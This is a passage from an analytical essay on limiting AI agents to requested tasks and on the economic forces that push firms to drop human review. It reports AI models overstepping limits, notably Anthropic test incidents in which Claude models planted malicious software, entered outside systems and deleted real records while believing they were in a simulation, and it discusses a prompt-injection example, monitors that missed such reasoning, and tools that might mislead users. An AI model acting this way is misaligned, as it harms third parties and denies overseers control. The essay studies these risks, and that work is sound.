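5. It goes ahead only if the person, who now understands the decision, approves it.

The leash requires more than the click on "OK" that opens an ordinary approval gate, and the AI may have to work hard to get approval. Suppose an AI that runs a factory wants to switch to a cheaper solvent. Before it could place the order, the manager might have to spend an afternoon learning why purity matters and what the new solvent could do to the machines, then answering questions about it.

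Schulman thought developers could start on a simple version immediately. An assistant that asks before it spends money or gives a password to another website is harder for a fraudster to exploit. He expected the work to be challenging but "doable with current alignment tech".

He also called the idea deeply flawed. The leash slows things down, so there would be a lot of pressure to remove it. He was more worried that once regulators became involved, they would face pressure to stop AI from doing work it ought to be allowed to do. A rule meant to keep people informed could end up protecting their jobs whether or not they understood anything. New York's subway trains still have conductors, he said, because the conductors' union lobbied for them. If every occupation did the same, people would lose many of the benefits of AI.

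Another problem, which Schulman did not raise, is that the AI requesting approval also teaches the lesson and writes the quiz. A manager could get full marks after hearing only the case for the solvent. An independent expert or a separate AI could set the questions instead, but that would make each approval slower and more expensive.

### What a request leaves unsaid

An AI that followed only the literal words of a request would often be less safe. OpenAI gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. People also leave out the word "not", or paste in text they haven't read. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes an article about productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The article ends with an instruction to search the user's email for sensitive information and forward it to a stranger. A literal reading would treat this as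 part of the user's request. The assistant should instead write the summary and ask about the strange instruction.

So the limit has to apply to what people mean, which makes it only as reliable as the AI's interpretation of their requests.

Any large task includes steps that nobody mentioned. A programmer who asks for a bug fix expects the agent to read files and run tests, and would be annoyed to have to request each one. OpenAI's 2025 rule allows an assistant to pursue goals that the instructions directly state or "logically" dictate. This could still lead to harm when a task is impossible without some harmful step, because an agent determined to finish might conclude that its instructions dictate that step.

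### The incidents in Anthropic's security tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The instructions did not specify which systems were part of the exercise. They said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours in each run, without human intervention or the cybersecurity safeguards in Anthropic's released models.

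All the models stuck to the task, and Anthropic found no sign that any had pursued a goal of its own, worked with other agents or tried to evade oversight. Yet Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public repository, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model went on to enter a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because its systems were reachable and it had the same name as the fictional target. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

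Anthropic identified two faults. One was recklessness: the models kept trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. The other was biased reasoning. Mythos 5 repeatedly concluded that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When researchers reran the model from various points in the incident and made the evidence clearer, it acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded better, going ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. A clear statement of scope might therefore have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident, but it is less clear that it would have stopped Mythos 5.

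In July, Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures, mostly because of the models' statements that they believed they were in a simulation. It later decided that it had relied too heavily on those statements.

This doesn't show that agents often behave this way. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. The models had also been told to attack something, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated repeat of its test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models behaved harmfully about 30% of the time, and only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated.

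Still, these incidents show that a requested task doesn't always keep an AI's conduct within bounds. The tasks were explicit requests with a definite end, but nobody had limited how the AI could carry them out. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. An agent held to a task also needs a way to give up and report that it can't finish.

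The Mythos 5 incident also poses a problem for Schulman's leash. Some automated monitors that Anthropic tested, which read a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the incident because the reasoning led them to classify the setting as simulated and the harm as not real. If such a model had been required to teach a person before acting, it might have taught them the same mistake. But Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

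### Roles, other agents and unprompted help

Open-ended delegation makes it hard to agree on a scope in advance. A person can list the sub-goals involved in booking a trip, but when an agent runs a whole department, much of its job is to discover what needs doing. Under OpenAI's 2025 rule, the assistant should seek approval if a broader scope would substantially improve the results. That is sensible for a single task, but in an ongoing role a broader scope would nearly always improve the results, so the agent will keep asking for more. Each extension may be reasonable, yet after a year the manager may have approved an arrangement she would have rejected at the start.

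Agents that instruct other agents pose a different problem. In 2025, OpenAI prohibited its models from creating sub-agents without authorisation. It also required every sub-agent to stay within the scope the user had agreed to and to obey any order to stop. According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 Spec also prohibits models from getting round a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly.

These rules can work inside one company's system, but they are harder to apply when an agent receives an instruction from outside, because the agent may not be able to tell whether a person requested it. In OpenAI's format, a message labelled as coming from the user may contain a person's words or other data the developer supplied. A model running inside another company's application cannot tell whether it has a user separate from the developer. The surrounding software could help by attaching a tamper-proof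 record of the original human request to every instruction that follows from it. Companies would have to agree on a standard for these records, and an agent could still misread the request.

Always-on assistants break the rule most directly, by starting work nobody asked for. A compromise would let an assistant research and make suggestions unprompted, but act only once the user agrees. OpenAI's dots partly work this way: they have read-only tools for research they start themselves. But reading can have effects too. In 2025, OpenAI counted a web request containing sensitive information as a side effect. If an assistant finds a clinic appointment in the user's calendar and looks up the treatment, it may reveal something about the user's health to the website it visits.

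The compromise also changes the person's role. She can reject every suggestion, but she is now responding to a list of tasks that a machine drew up. Busy people may welcome this, though it differs from an arrangement in which every task begins with something a person wanted.

### Harmful requests and emergencies

An AI limited to requested tasks may act only when someone asks it to, but it doesn't have to do everything people request. It can refuse to help with a crime, for example, without breaking the limit. In OpenAI's chain of command, the company's firmest rules override anything a developer or user says, and if two of those rules conflict, the model should do nothing.

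A harder case is what an AI should do when it refuses to help and suspects that the user will go ahead anyway. The 2025 Spec prohibits models from reporting people on their own initiative. OpenAI instead uses automated systems to monitor for violations, and it may refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police after human review. A person therefore decides whether to report someone, but this process takes longer and works only if the company is monitoring.

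In an emergency, waiting for instructions can do damage. Suppose a laboratory asks an agent to record the temperature of its freezers overnight. One freezer fails, and nobody answers the phone. The agent could switch the freezer to a backup supply, but nobody has asked it to. OpenAI's 2025 Spec allows no exceptions to the agreed scope, even where an action outside it seems to be in the user's best interest, so an agent that follows the Spec would let the samples thaw.

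The laboratory could have authorised the switch in advance, which is the obvious solution for emergencies that people can foresee. For other emergencies, designers must either accept some avoidable losses or let the AI decide what counts as an emergency. Mythos 5 is a warning about letting the AI decide, because a model that finds reasons to believe whatever lets it continue could also find reasons to believe there is an emergency. A reasonable exception might cover only actions that a person can easily reverse, and require the AI to report them at once. That would save the samples, but it would not help where the only useful action is irreversible.

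Stopping an agent can also do harm. An agent that halts halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system could leave doctors with neither the old records nor the new ones. OpenAI told its models to limit the damage from a sudden shutdown by preparing before they take irreversible steps, for example by making backups.

### Can serving people's intentions weaken their control?

In the failures described so far, an AI does something its user didn't want. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that people can lose control even to an AI that always does what they want. They use "agency" to mean, roughly, people's power to control their present and future goals.

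Mitelut and colleagues say that most proposals for safe AI treat human intentions as fixed inputs for the AI to satisfy. But an AI that people consult every day also influences what they intend. A system designed to satisfy intentions can succeed by giving people what they want, or by changing what they want to something it can easily provide. Mitelut and colleagues argue that the second method eventually becomes the simplest solution to the system's optimisation problem. This can happen even if the system doesn't seek power or intend that anyone should lose control.

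For example, an assistant might suggest ways for a woman to spend her evenings and learn from the suggestions she accepts. She enjoys films, concerts, cooking and seeing friends, but accepts films slightly more often, so the assistant suggests more of them. She gets used to staying in, and her friends stop calling. A year later she asks for a film every night. Each request is sincere and the assistant fulfills it, but she has fewer options than she had a year earlier.

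Mitelut and colleagues tested the idea in simple simulations, in which learning programs recommended actions to simulated people. The programs were truthful and coerced nobody, but small chance biases in their recommendations could still grow. When the programs could affect people's values, those values sometimes changed drastically, even though the programs' influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences. The simulations show that such drift is possible, but not how much of it happens to real people, who have friends, habits and moods that a simple model leaves out. The argument is also mainly about superhuman AI rather than the chatbots of 2023.

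Mitelut and colleagues conclude that designers should make preserving human agency a separate goal, and suggest fixed limits on how much an AI may influence people's values. One objection is that a properly aligned AI would already protect its users' agency, because people don't want to lose it. Someone who asks for a cure for cancer, for example, is not also asking to lose control of her life. Mitelut and colleagues reject this objection because if an AI can alter what people want, it could also alter how much they mind losing control, so their wishes are not a reliable safeguard.

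I think they are right about the reply but that their remedy has a serious problem.

Because people cannot foresee the consequences of a superhuman AI's actions, Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to increasingly take over judging which actions preserve human agency. Such an AI might refuse the woman's request for a film, or steer her towards a concert, because it had calculated that she would be freer in the long run. This is hard to reconcile with acting only on request. They even consider it feasible that AI systems that choose people's goals for them could be safer.

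A loss of agency is also hard to distinguish from ordinary influence. Teachers and friends change what people want, often for the better. Mitelut and colleagues accept that defining agency is a significant theoretical challenge.

OpenAI's 2026 Spec contains a more modest safeguard. According to 日本時事新聞, if a user has said they want to learn a skill and then asks the model to do the work for them, the model should briefly mention the conflict. The user then chooses whether to hand over the work or do it with the model. This protects a goal that the user has stated and may have forgotten, but it doesn't help the woman with the films, who never told the assistant that she wanted to keep seeing her friends.

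### Would a planner recommend making itself an agent?

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool AI, which only gives advice for people to carry out, might not avoid most of these problems for long. Suppose someone asks it for the best realistic plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have. A good plan uses those resources as effectively as possible, and they include the AI itself, which is clever and could perhaps improve itself. So for almost any goal, the best plan would be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal, and the smarter the AI, the better the plan.

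This need not be explicit in the plan. The plan might be a complicated scheme that produces an agent as a side effect, or one that leads people to consult the tool constantly and always take its advice. Armstrong added that the tool might also have a reason to mislead people about what the plan would do, depending on how its designers had programmed its preferences.

A commenter argued in response that a tool does nothing by default, and that one told to complete a finite task and stop would be disobeying if it created an agent that carried on. The reply was that a tool can suggest a plan and stop as instructed, but the plan still turns it into an agent. An instruction to stop calculating doesn't limit what happens when people follow the advice. To close that gap, designers would have to specify that the plan itself should have little lasting impact, which is much harder.

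Other commenters doubted that the argument applies to real software, since someone who asks Google Maps the way to Tunbridge Wells doesn't get directions to Timbuktu. One suggested that a tool would first need to be able to think about modifying itself, which a route planner cannot do. Another expected future tools to develop gradually from earlier ones that had never turned into agents, and wanted a reason to expect a sudden break. The defence of Armstrong's argument was only that it certainly holds in a toy example, and that it would take much longer to establish how far it extends to the real world.

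The claim about hidden motives also assumes that the tool cares whether anyone carries out its plan, and a tool that merely ranks plans need not care. The simpler claim, that the best plan may be to let the AI act, doesn't need this assumption and is often true. If a shop owner asks a chatbot how to answer 300 customer emails a day, an honest answer may well be to connect the chatbot to her inbox. If she refuses, she has to keep answering the emails herself.

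Another commenter asked how anyone would stop people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". None of the mechanisms above prevents this, because the people who set the permissions and approval gates can also remove them.

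## Why does a firm gain by removing the person?

A firm that requires people to approve an AI's actions pays their wages and loses the work the AI could have done while waiting for them. If the firm removes the approval step, it avoids both losses, but it must then deal with the mistakes those people would have caught. As AI improves, it could do more work in the time it spends waiting, and it makes fewer mistakes, so the firm has more reason to remove people.

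### Agents get things done, and learn by doing

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents have two advantages over tools, one of which is that customers want results. Someone who opens Google Maps wants to get to their destination, preferably without driving, and an investor would rather have money than advice about which shares to hold. A tool leaves the last step to its user, so a competitor can win customers by selling a product that does that step for them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly explains that AI companies build agents because it makes business sense and users want them.

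Branwen also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which examples to study, how long to think about each one, and which experiment to run next, whereas a pure tool learns from whatever data people give it. Statisticians use the same advantage when they check a trial's results as they arrive, and can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a trial of fixed size would need.

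Branwen also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose to do nothing except give advice, in which case it is a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and enough time for the gains from its experiments to make up for the losses, which a hospital may not want to accept.

However, most software is still passive and sells very well. A spreadsheet does nothing until somebody types in it, and spreadsheets that act on their own have not replaced it. Trading programs do act without asking, but their owners restrict them tightly because a program with more freedom could lose their money or break the law. The argument about learning is also weaker than it seems, because a laboratory could let an AI choose its own training examples and still forbid it to send an email.

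This reply shows that more agency doesn't always make a better product. But people like spreadsheets to be passive because they want to do the work themselves. Few people want to pay invoices themselves, so a passive program leaves them with a chore. Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

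### A faster machine makes the person look slower

Branwen's argument about speed rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the steps that haven't been sped up limit how much faster the whole process can get. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, better software can at most double the speed of those decisions.

Suppose a job takes 50 minutes of machine work and 10 minutes of human approval. Removing the approval cuts the total from 60 minutes to 50, which makes the job 1.2 times faster, and few managers would risk much for that. If the machine becomes ten times faster, its work takes 5 minutes but the approval still takes 10. Removing the person then cuts the total from 15 minutes to 5, which makes the job three times faster. If the machine becomes a hundred times faster than it was at the start, removing the person makes the job 21 times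 faster.

In general, if the machine needs *m* minutes and the person needs *h*, removing the person multiplies the speed by

(*m* + *h*) / *m* = 1 + *h*/*m*.

The gain from removing the person grows without limit as *m* shrinks, even though the person works as fast as before. A firm that keeps the approval can never do this job more than six times faster than it originally did. Branwen concludes that a firm may well replace the person with an AI that is worse in many other ways, as long as it is much faster or cheaper.

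Removing the person saves the same ten minutes per job, however fast the machine is. If the firm has a fixed number of jobs and nobody is waiting for them, it saves no more in wages with a fast machine than with a slow one. A faster machine adds to the pressure to remove the person when delay costs money, as it does in trading, or when the speed lets the firm take on more work. Running day and night, the original machine finishes about 29 jobs a day, and one person working eight hours can approve 48. The faster machine finishes 288, so the firm needs six approvers to keep up.

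*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) followed 802 developers for 28 months at a software company that told its engineers to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes roughly tripled while the number of human reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review. The company kept up mainly by moving review to AI.

In other occupations, reviewing and correcting AI output can use up most of the time that AI saves. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on tasks based on the real work of professionals in 44 occupations. OpenAI announced that the best models could do these tasks roughly 100 times faster than the experts. But when an expert reviewed the output and redid whatever failed, GPT-5 made the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster.

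*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses these figures to calculate how much faster a better model could make the work. An expert needed nearly seven hours to do the average task and almost two to review the model's attempt. If an expert still spent that long on every review, even a perfect model would make the work at most about 3.6 times faster. The models of 2026 are much better than GPT-5 and should come closer to that limit, but only a shorter review can raise it. A firm that trusted its model enough to skip the review could hope for close to the full hundredfold speedup.

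Reviews get shorter as AI makes fewer mistakes, but slowly. In Lijo's model of a person searching a draft for an error, each tenfold drop in the error rate saves the same number of minutes, so going from 90% accuracy to 99% saves as much checking time as going from 99% to 99.9%.

### When a review is worth its cost

A review pays when

error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of the review.

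The left-hand side is the loss that an average review prevents. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a more general version for software that reads financial documents. Suppose the software reads an entry correctly with probability *q*, an error costs *L*, a review costs *c*, and an error remains after the review with probability *r*. Then review is worthwhile if and only if

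*q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*.

Here 1 − *q* is the error rate before the review and *r* is the error rate after it, so the reviewer lowers the error rate by the difference between them. Therefore, no single confidence level is right for every entry. A firm should check the total on a bill at a confidence level where it would accept the reference number without review.

Suppose a company uses the rule to assess an AI that pays its suppliers' invoices. The AI gets 1% of them wrong. A clerk catches 60% of the errors at a cost of $3 per review, though measured catch rates vary widely between real jobs. An error that gets through costs the company $400, mostly money it can't recover. It costs suppliers another $600, because they must chase the missing payment and borrow in the meantime.

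For the company, a review is worth 0.01 × 0.6 × $400 = $2.40, less than the $3 it costs, so the company drops it. For everyone together, including the suppliers, the review is worth 0.01 × 0.6 × $1,000 = $6, twice its cost. Over a million invoices, dropping the review gains the company $600,000 and loses its suppliers $3.6 million. Economists call the suppliers' loss an *externality*, a cost or benefit to people who had no part in the decision that produced it. The managers calculated correctly and didn't put too much faith in the AI, but they left out the suppliers' losses because those don't appear in the company's accounts.

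Now suppose the AI improves until it gets only 0.25% of invoices wrong. The review then prevents $1.50 of harm to society but still costs $3, so the company is right to drop it. A permanent rule that a person must approve every invoice would force the company to keep paying for the review.

The company gains by dropping the review once the error rate falls below 1.25%, but the review is worth its cost to society until the rate falls to 0.5%, so the company removes the clerk too early. If the law made the company pay for its suppliers' losses, the two thresholds would be the same. An AI that improves quickly might get from the first threshold to the second in only a few months. But the gap is much wider where outsiders have more to lose. If each error cost them $60,000 instead of $600, the review would be worth its cost to society until the error rate fell to about 0.008%, and the company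 would still drop it at 1.25%.

The simple rule leaves out several factors that the study of financial documents lists, including differences in skill between reviewers, delays while work waits in a queue, and mistakes that reviewers introduce. These mistakes matter more as AI improves. Suppose the clerk wrongly "corrects" one good invoice in a thousand. This hardly matters when the AI's error rate is 1%, but once that rate falls below about 0.17%, the clerk causes more errors than they catch, and the company should stop the reviews even if they cost nothing.

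Branwen describes a similar change in "advanced chess", in which people played with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to look for blunders. Later, the players mostly chose among moves that several programs suggested. By around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided the games, including some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

### Reviewing some of the work

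The company can also review only some of the invoices. Suppose the AI can mark a tenth of them as doubtful, and that tenth contains 80% of its errors. The error rate among the marked invoices is then 8%, and reviewing one of them is worth $19.20 to the company. Among the rest, the error rate is about 0.22%, and a review is worth only $1.33 even to society. The company and society would now both choose to review only the marked invoices, so a good warning signal can remove the conflict between them.

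A firm that has people review only the cases an AI flags is exposed to the errors the AI misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for SNAP, the programme that helps poor Americans buy food. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, and people reviewed only the flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions reached their target for payment errors. When people also carried out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, 25 did. When the AI flagged every error it could detect, these numbers rose only to 21 and 27, because there were some kinds of error it could not detect.

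Buyers often don't find out how well a system warns them when it is likely to be wrong. According to *The Checking Problem* (2026), which discusses AI in regulated firms, every trial of a new system reports its accuracy, but almost none report whether it gives such warnings. The paper also explains why the cost of checking matters more in some jobs than in others. When software copies figures from a form, a person can check them much faster than they could copy them, so the software pays for itself even if somebody checks everything. When the work calls for judgement, checking can take nearly as long as deciding, so a firm that reviews the work properly saves almost nothing by using AI. The firm then has a strong reason to drop either the AI or the review, and errors are also hardest to spot in this kind of work.

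Firms may also be wrong about the AI's error rate. In one of Lijo's examples, a worker believes that an AI makes errors a tenth as often as it does. She checks less and appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but the extra errors take so long to fix that the total loss is 33.5 minutes. Her manager sees the 12 minutes on a timesheet, but the work of fixing the errors may fall to another department or company months later.

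Careful testing can correct such beliefs. To be 95% confident that the AI gets fewer than 0.5% of invoices wrong, the company would need to check about 600 and find no errors. Even an AI with a true error rate of 0.25% would pass that test less than a quarter of the time, so a fair trial would have to be several times larger. A company that pays a million invoices a year can easily run such a trial, but a firm that designs three bridges a year can't collect enough cases.

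### The economy-wide version

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) extends the problem from one firm to a whole economy. It argues that people's capacity to check what machines produce will soon replace the supply of intelligence as the limit on growth. Its model compares two costs for every task.

The *cost to automate* a task falls as computing power and knowledge accumulate. In the simplest version of the model, this cost is *i*/*K*, where *i* is the task's difficulty, from 0 to 1, and *K* is computing power. Firms automate a task when the cost is lower than the wage *w*.

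The *cost to verify* is *w* × *t*/*S*, where *S* is the checker's experience and *t* is the time it takes to learn whether a result is good. That time may be milliseconds for an error in a program and years for an investment in a new company. The checker remains answerable for the result throughout those years, even when not working on it, and the model includes this in the cost. Firms verify a task when the cost is within their budget for checking, *B*.

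Together the two conditions divide all work into four zones, shown here with invented examples:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone: copying dates from forms | Runaway risk zone: writing a ten-year business strategy |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone: fitting a kitchen | Pure tacit zone: judging whether a new partner will be loyal |

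More computing power moves tasks from the bottom row to the top, but does not by itself move them from right to left. Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that machines can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify, and they expect it to widen.

Firms could respond by leaving the tasks in the runaway risk zone to people. The model explains why they don't. A firm chooses its checking budget *B* to make the following total as small as possible:

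*C*(*B*) + *ℓ*(1 − *τ*)(1 − *s*(*B*))*N*.

*C* is what the firm spends on checking, *N* is the amount of work its agents do, and *s* is the share of that work that somebody checks. *τ* measures how closely the agents' behaviour matches what people intended, from 0 to 1. *ℓ* is the price the firm itself pays for unchecked work that goes wrong. If *ℓ* is close to zero, so is everything after the plus sign, and the firm minimises its costs by checking as little as it can. This generalises the invoice case, where *ℓ* reflects how much of the $1,000 loss falls on the firm.

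Catalini and colleagues call the harm to everyone else a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the bad work looks like good work when it is delivered. A program can pass all its tests and still contain a security hole. An investment fund can earn steady profits for years by taking a risk that only shows up in a crash. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Murray quotes Catalini comparing this to a debt: "at some point, it'll come due".

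The supply of checkers may shrink at the same time. In the model, people gain experience through routine work and through deliberate practice, such as simulations, and their experience fades at a rate *d*:

change in *S* = routine work + practice − *dS*.

The stock of experience eventually settles at (routine work + practice)/*d*. Suppose automation replaces half of the routine work, mostly work done by juniors, and nobody practices with simulations before or after. In the long run, experience falls by half and each check costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". If experience fades by 10% a year, the first half of the decline takes about seven years, so a firm that stopped hiring juniors today would notice little at first.

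Each time a senior expert corrects an AI's work, the correction can become training data that helps the AI work without the expert next time. An expert who refuses to provide corrections gains little, since a rival will probably provide them for pay.

### Which assumptions matter?

The model contains no estimates from data, so its conclusions are only as good as its assumptions. One of the weakest is that unverified work adds nothing to output. Catalini and colleagues count only the agents' verified work in their production equation. But if the invoice AI has an error rate of 0.25%, paying invoices without review is useful, and better than paying a clerk to check them. The model therefore overstates what an economy loses when it stops checking reliable machines.

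The measurability gap can also understate the danger. If machines can cheaply do 60% of all tasks and people can afford to verify 60%, the gap is zero. But if people can afford to verify only half of the tasks that machines do, half of the automated work goes unchecked. Catalini and colleagues recognise this and say that the risk comes from the unverified part of automated work, but in their equation, how far AI drifts from what people intend still depends on the gap.

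Catalini and colleagues haven't settled how experience affects the cost of checking either. In their core model, the checker's wage is fixed, so more experience makes checking cheaper. In an extension, wages rise faster than experience, so by the same formula a more experienced checker costs more per check. If that held across the whole economy, losing experience would make checking cheaper, which is the opposite of what the missing junior loop requires. Perhaps experts' wages rise because experts are scarce, in which case the argument would still hold. But the core model takes wages as given, and the full treatment of the extensions is left to a later version.

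The missing junior loop also arises only if nobody replaces the practice that junior workers lose. Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. This suggests that junior jobs are disappearing, but it doesn't measure how well people will be able to check work in ten years.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that foresees the loss of skill and can pay for training. In the paper's numerical example, an organisation with an excellent automated checker finds 99.3% of errors while the checker works. It gives its staff no routine practice, and they find only 21.5% of errors when the checker first fails. An organisation with a poorer checker finds 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75% when it fails. The first organisation chooses to forgo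 practice even though it foresees the loss of skill, because a good checker makes human skill less valuable on most days.

Gan and Gan also give reasons to think the loss is avoidable. In their example, the difference between the two organisations shrinks to six percentage points within ten periods because the first begins retraining at once. People can also practise outside ordinary work. For some medical skills, simulation with deliberate practice has produced better results than traditional clinical training. In the United States, nuclear reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts every quarter to keep their active status. Losing junior work therefore reduces the supply of checkers only if nobody pays for substitute practice. A single firm may be reluctant to pay, since the people it trains can leave for a competitor.

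### Can AI check AI?

Catalini and colleagues expect firms to replace human checkers with AI as soon as that is cheaper. If AI could check AI well, this would solve most of the problem, because checking would become cheaper along with everything else. But they expect an AI checker to have much the same training as the AI it checks, and so the same blind spots. Their model includes a penalty for these shared blind spots, which they assume is much larger than one. They don't estimate the penalty, although their pessimism about the human bottleneck depends heavily on it.

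In the invoice case, suppose a second AI checks every invoice for five cents. The company drops the clerk whether the second AI catches 70% of the first AI's errors or only 20%. At 70%, 0.3% of invoices are still wrong. A clerk who catches 60% of those is worth $1.80 per invoice to society, less than the $3 the clerk costs, so the company can reasonably do without one. If the second AI shares the first one's blind spots and catches 20%, 0.8% of invoices are still wrong. The clerk is then worth $4.80 per invoice, and society would be better off if the company kept the clerk.

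At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the share of code changes that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Yet the share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and AI-written changes did not need an unusual number of bug fixes. This is evidence against a very large penalty from reduced human review, at least in programming, where tests reveal many errors quickly. It is weak evidence about hidden security holes, which Catalini and colleagues worry about most, because developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem. People also still reviewed about two-thirds of the changes. Some firms have gone further. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be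 reviewed by humans."

In 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated grader for GDPval to choose the better of two pieces of professional work. It already agreed with human experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other (71%). But a grader can agree with experts about which of two reports is better and still miss a false figure that appears in both.

Lijo tested AI checkers more directly, by having one AI check another's short briefs against the company filings they summarised. When Lijo told the checker the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When he told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs. It missed these errors because it checked fewer figures, not because it shared the other AI's blind spots. A firm could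 fix this fairly cheaply by telling the checker to check every figure.

Shared mistakes do happen, though, as with the Anthropic monitors that accepted Mythos 5's mistaken reasoning. Anthropic's newer monitors did better, so the size of the penalty seems to depend on the checker's design. Catalini and colleagues are too quick to assume that it must be large. A firm can estimate its own penalty by planting known errors in the work and counting how many the checker finds, but it will learn little about kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

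## Does competition force the change on those who would rather not make it?

A manager who wants to keep human review, and even thinks it worth the money, may still drop it because a rival has. Suppose two companies run payrolls for other businesses, and each has people check the AI's work before any wages go out. The table gives invented yearly profits in millions of dollars, with the first company's profit listed first.

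| | Second company keeps review | Second company drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **First company keeps review** | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| **First company drops review** | 14, 4 | 7, 7 |

If only one of two competing companies drops human review, it can cut its prices and take customers from the other. If both drop it, both cut prices, so neither gains customers, and both have to deal with more mistakes.

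If the second company keeps review, the first can raise its profit from 10 to 14 by dropping it. If the second drops review, the first can raise its profit from 4 to 7 by doing the same. Each company therefore earns more by dropping review, whatever the other does. They end up with 7 each, when they would have had 10 each if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to keep review doesn't solve it, because a company that believed its rival's promise would gain 4 by breaking its own.

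The table covers only the two companies. Their customers pay less, while some employees get their wages late, so the public may gain or lose overall. The dilemma also depends on the table's numbers. If review caught hardly any errors, both companies might earn 12 after dropping it, and neither would regret the change.

### What would let both companies keep review

The company that drops review first gains 4, but a failure that customers can see is one of several things that could cancel that gain. Suppose a payroll mistake costs a company without review 5 in lost business. The company then earns 9 instead of 14 if it alone drops review, and 2 instead of 7 if its rival drops review too, so keeping review is better whatever the rival does. This deterrent may be weaker for security holes, which can stay hidden for years, than for payroll mistakes, which come to light within days.

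Customers could also pay more for work that a person has checked. A premium of more than 4 a year would be enough, as long as customers can tell whether the person really checked the work or just clicked "approve".

Companies that compete year after year can punish each other. Suppose each keeps review until the other drops it, and then drops it for good. A company that drops review gains 4 in the first year and loses 3 in every later year. If it values each year's profit at a fraction *d* of the previous year's, keeping review pays when

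3*d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 4,

which means that *d* must be at least 4/7, or about 57%. Most established companies care about next year more than that. A start-up with a few months' cash may not, and neither may a company that expects AI to transform its market by next spring. The threat also fails if a company can't find out whether its rival still reviews anything.

Finally, a government can require companies to keep review and fine those that drop it. An expected fine above 4 is enough, but if inspectors catch only one offender in ten, the fine itself has to be above 40. The fine also has to apply to competitors abroad.

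### More competitors, more automation

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) finds a similar trap in a formal model with many firms. The firms replace workers with AI, and the workers then have less money to spend on what the firms sell.

For each task it automates, a firm saves *s*, the wage minus the cost of the AI. The whole industry loses *v* in sales, but with *N* equal firms, the one that automated the task bears only *v*/*N* of that loss. Each further task is harder to automate than the last, at a rate *k*. Each firm therefore automates a share of its tasks equal to

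(*s* − *v*/*N*)/*k*,

while the share that would maximise the firms' combined profits is (*s* − *v*)/*k*.

With a wage of $100 per task, the paper's illustrative values make *s* $70 and *v* $35. If *k* is $100, the firms would do best as a group by automating 35% of tasks. A monopolist would automate that share because it bears the whole loss of sales. Two competing firms would each automate 52.5%, ten would each automate 66.5%, and a very large number would approach 70%.

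Foresight doesn't help these firms, because a rival's automation lowers a firm's sales without changing what the firm gains by automating one more task. In an extended version of the model, better AI makes the problem worse because each firm expects to win customers from the others, but these gains cancel out.

The model has two relevant limitations. Its firms choose only once, so when Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that no voluntary agreement would hold, they leave out the yearly punishments that might sustain one. They also judge the outcome by profits and wages, so they don't count buyers' savings as a benefit, even though firms in the basic model produce as much as before and sell it for less.

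Competition can also eliminate people's jobs without any firm changing its policy. In the formal model of *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), the human share of the work may fall gradually within each firm. But if some firms employ only people and others use only machines, a small improvement in AI that makes machines the cheaper way to produce can abruptly put the all-human firms out of business.

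### When institutions no longer need people

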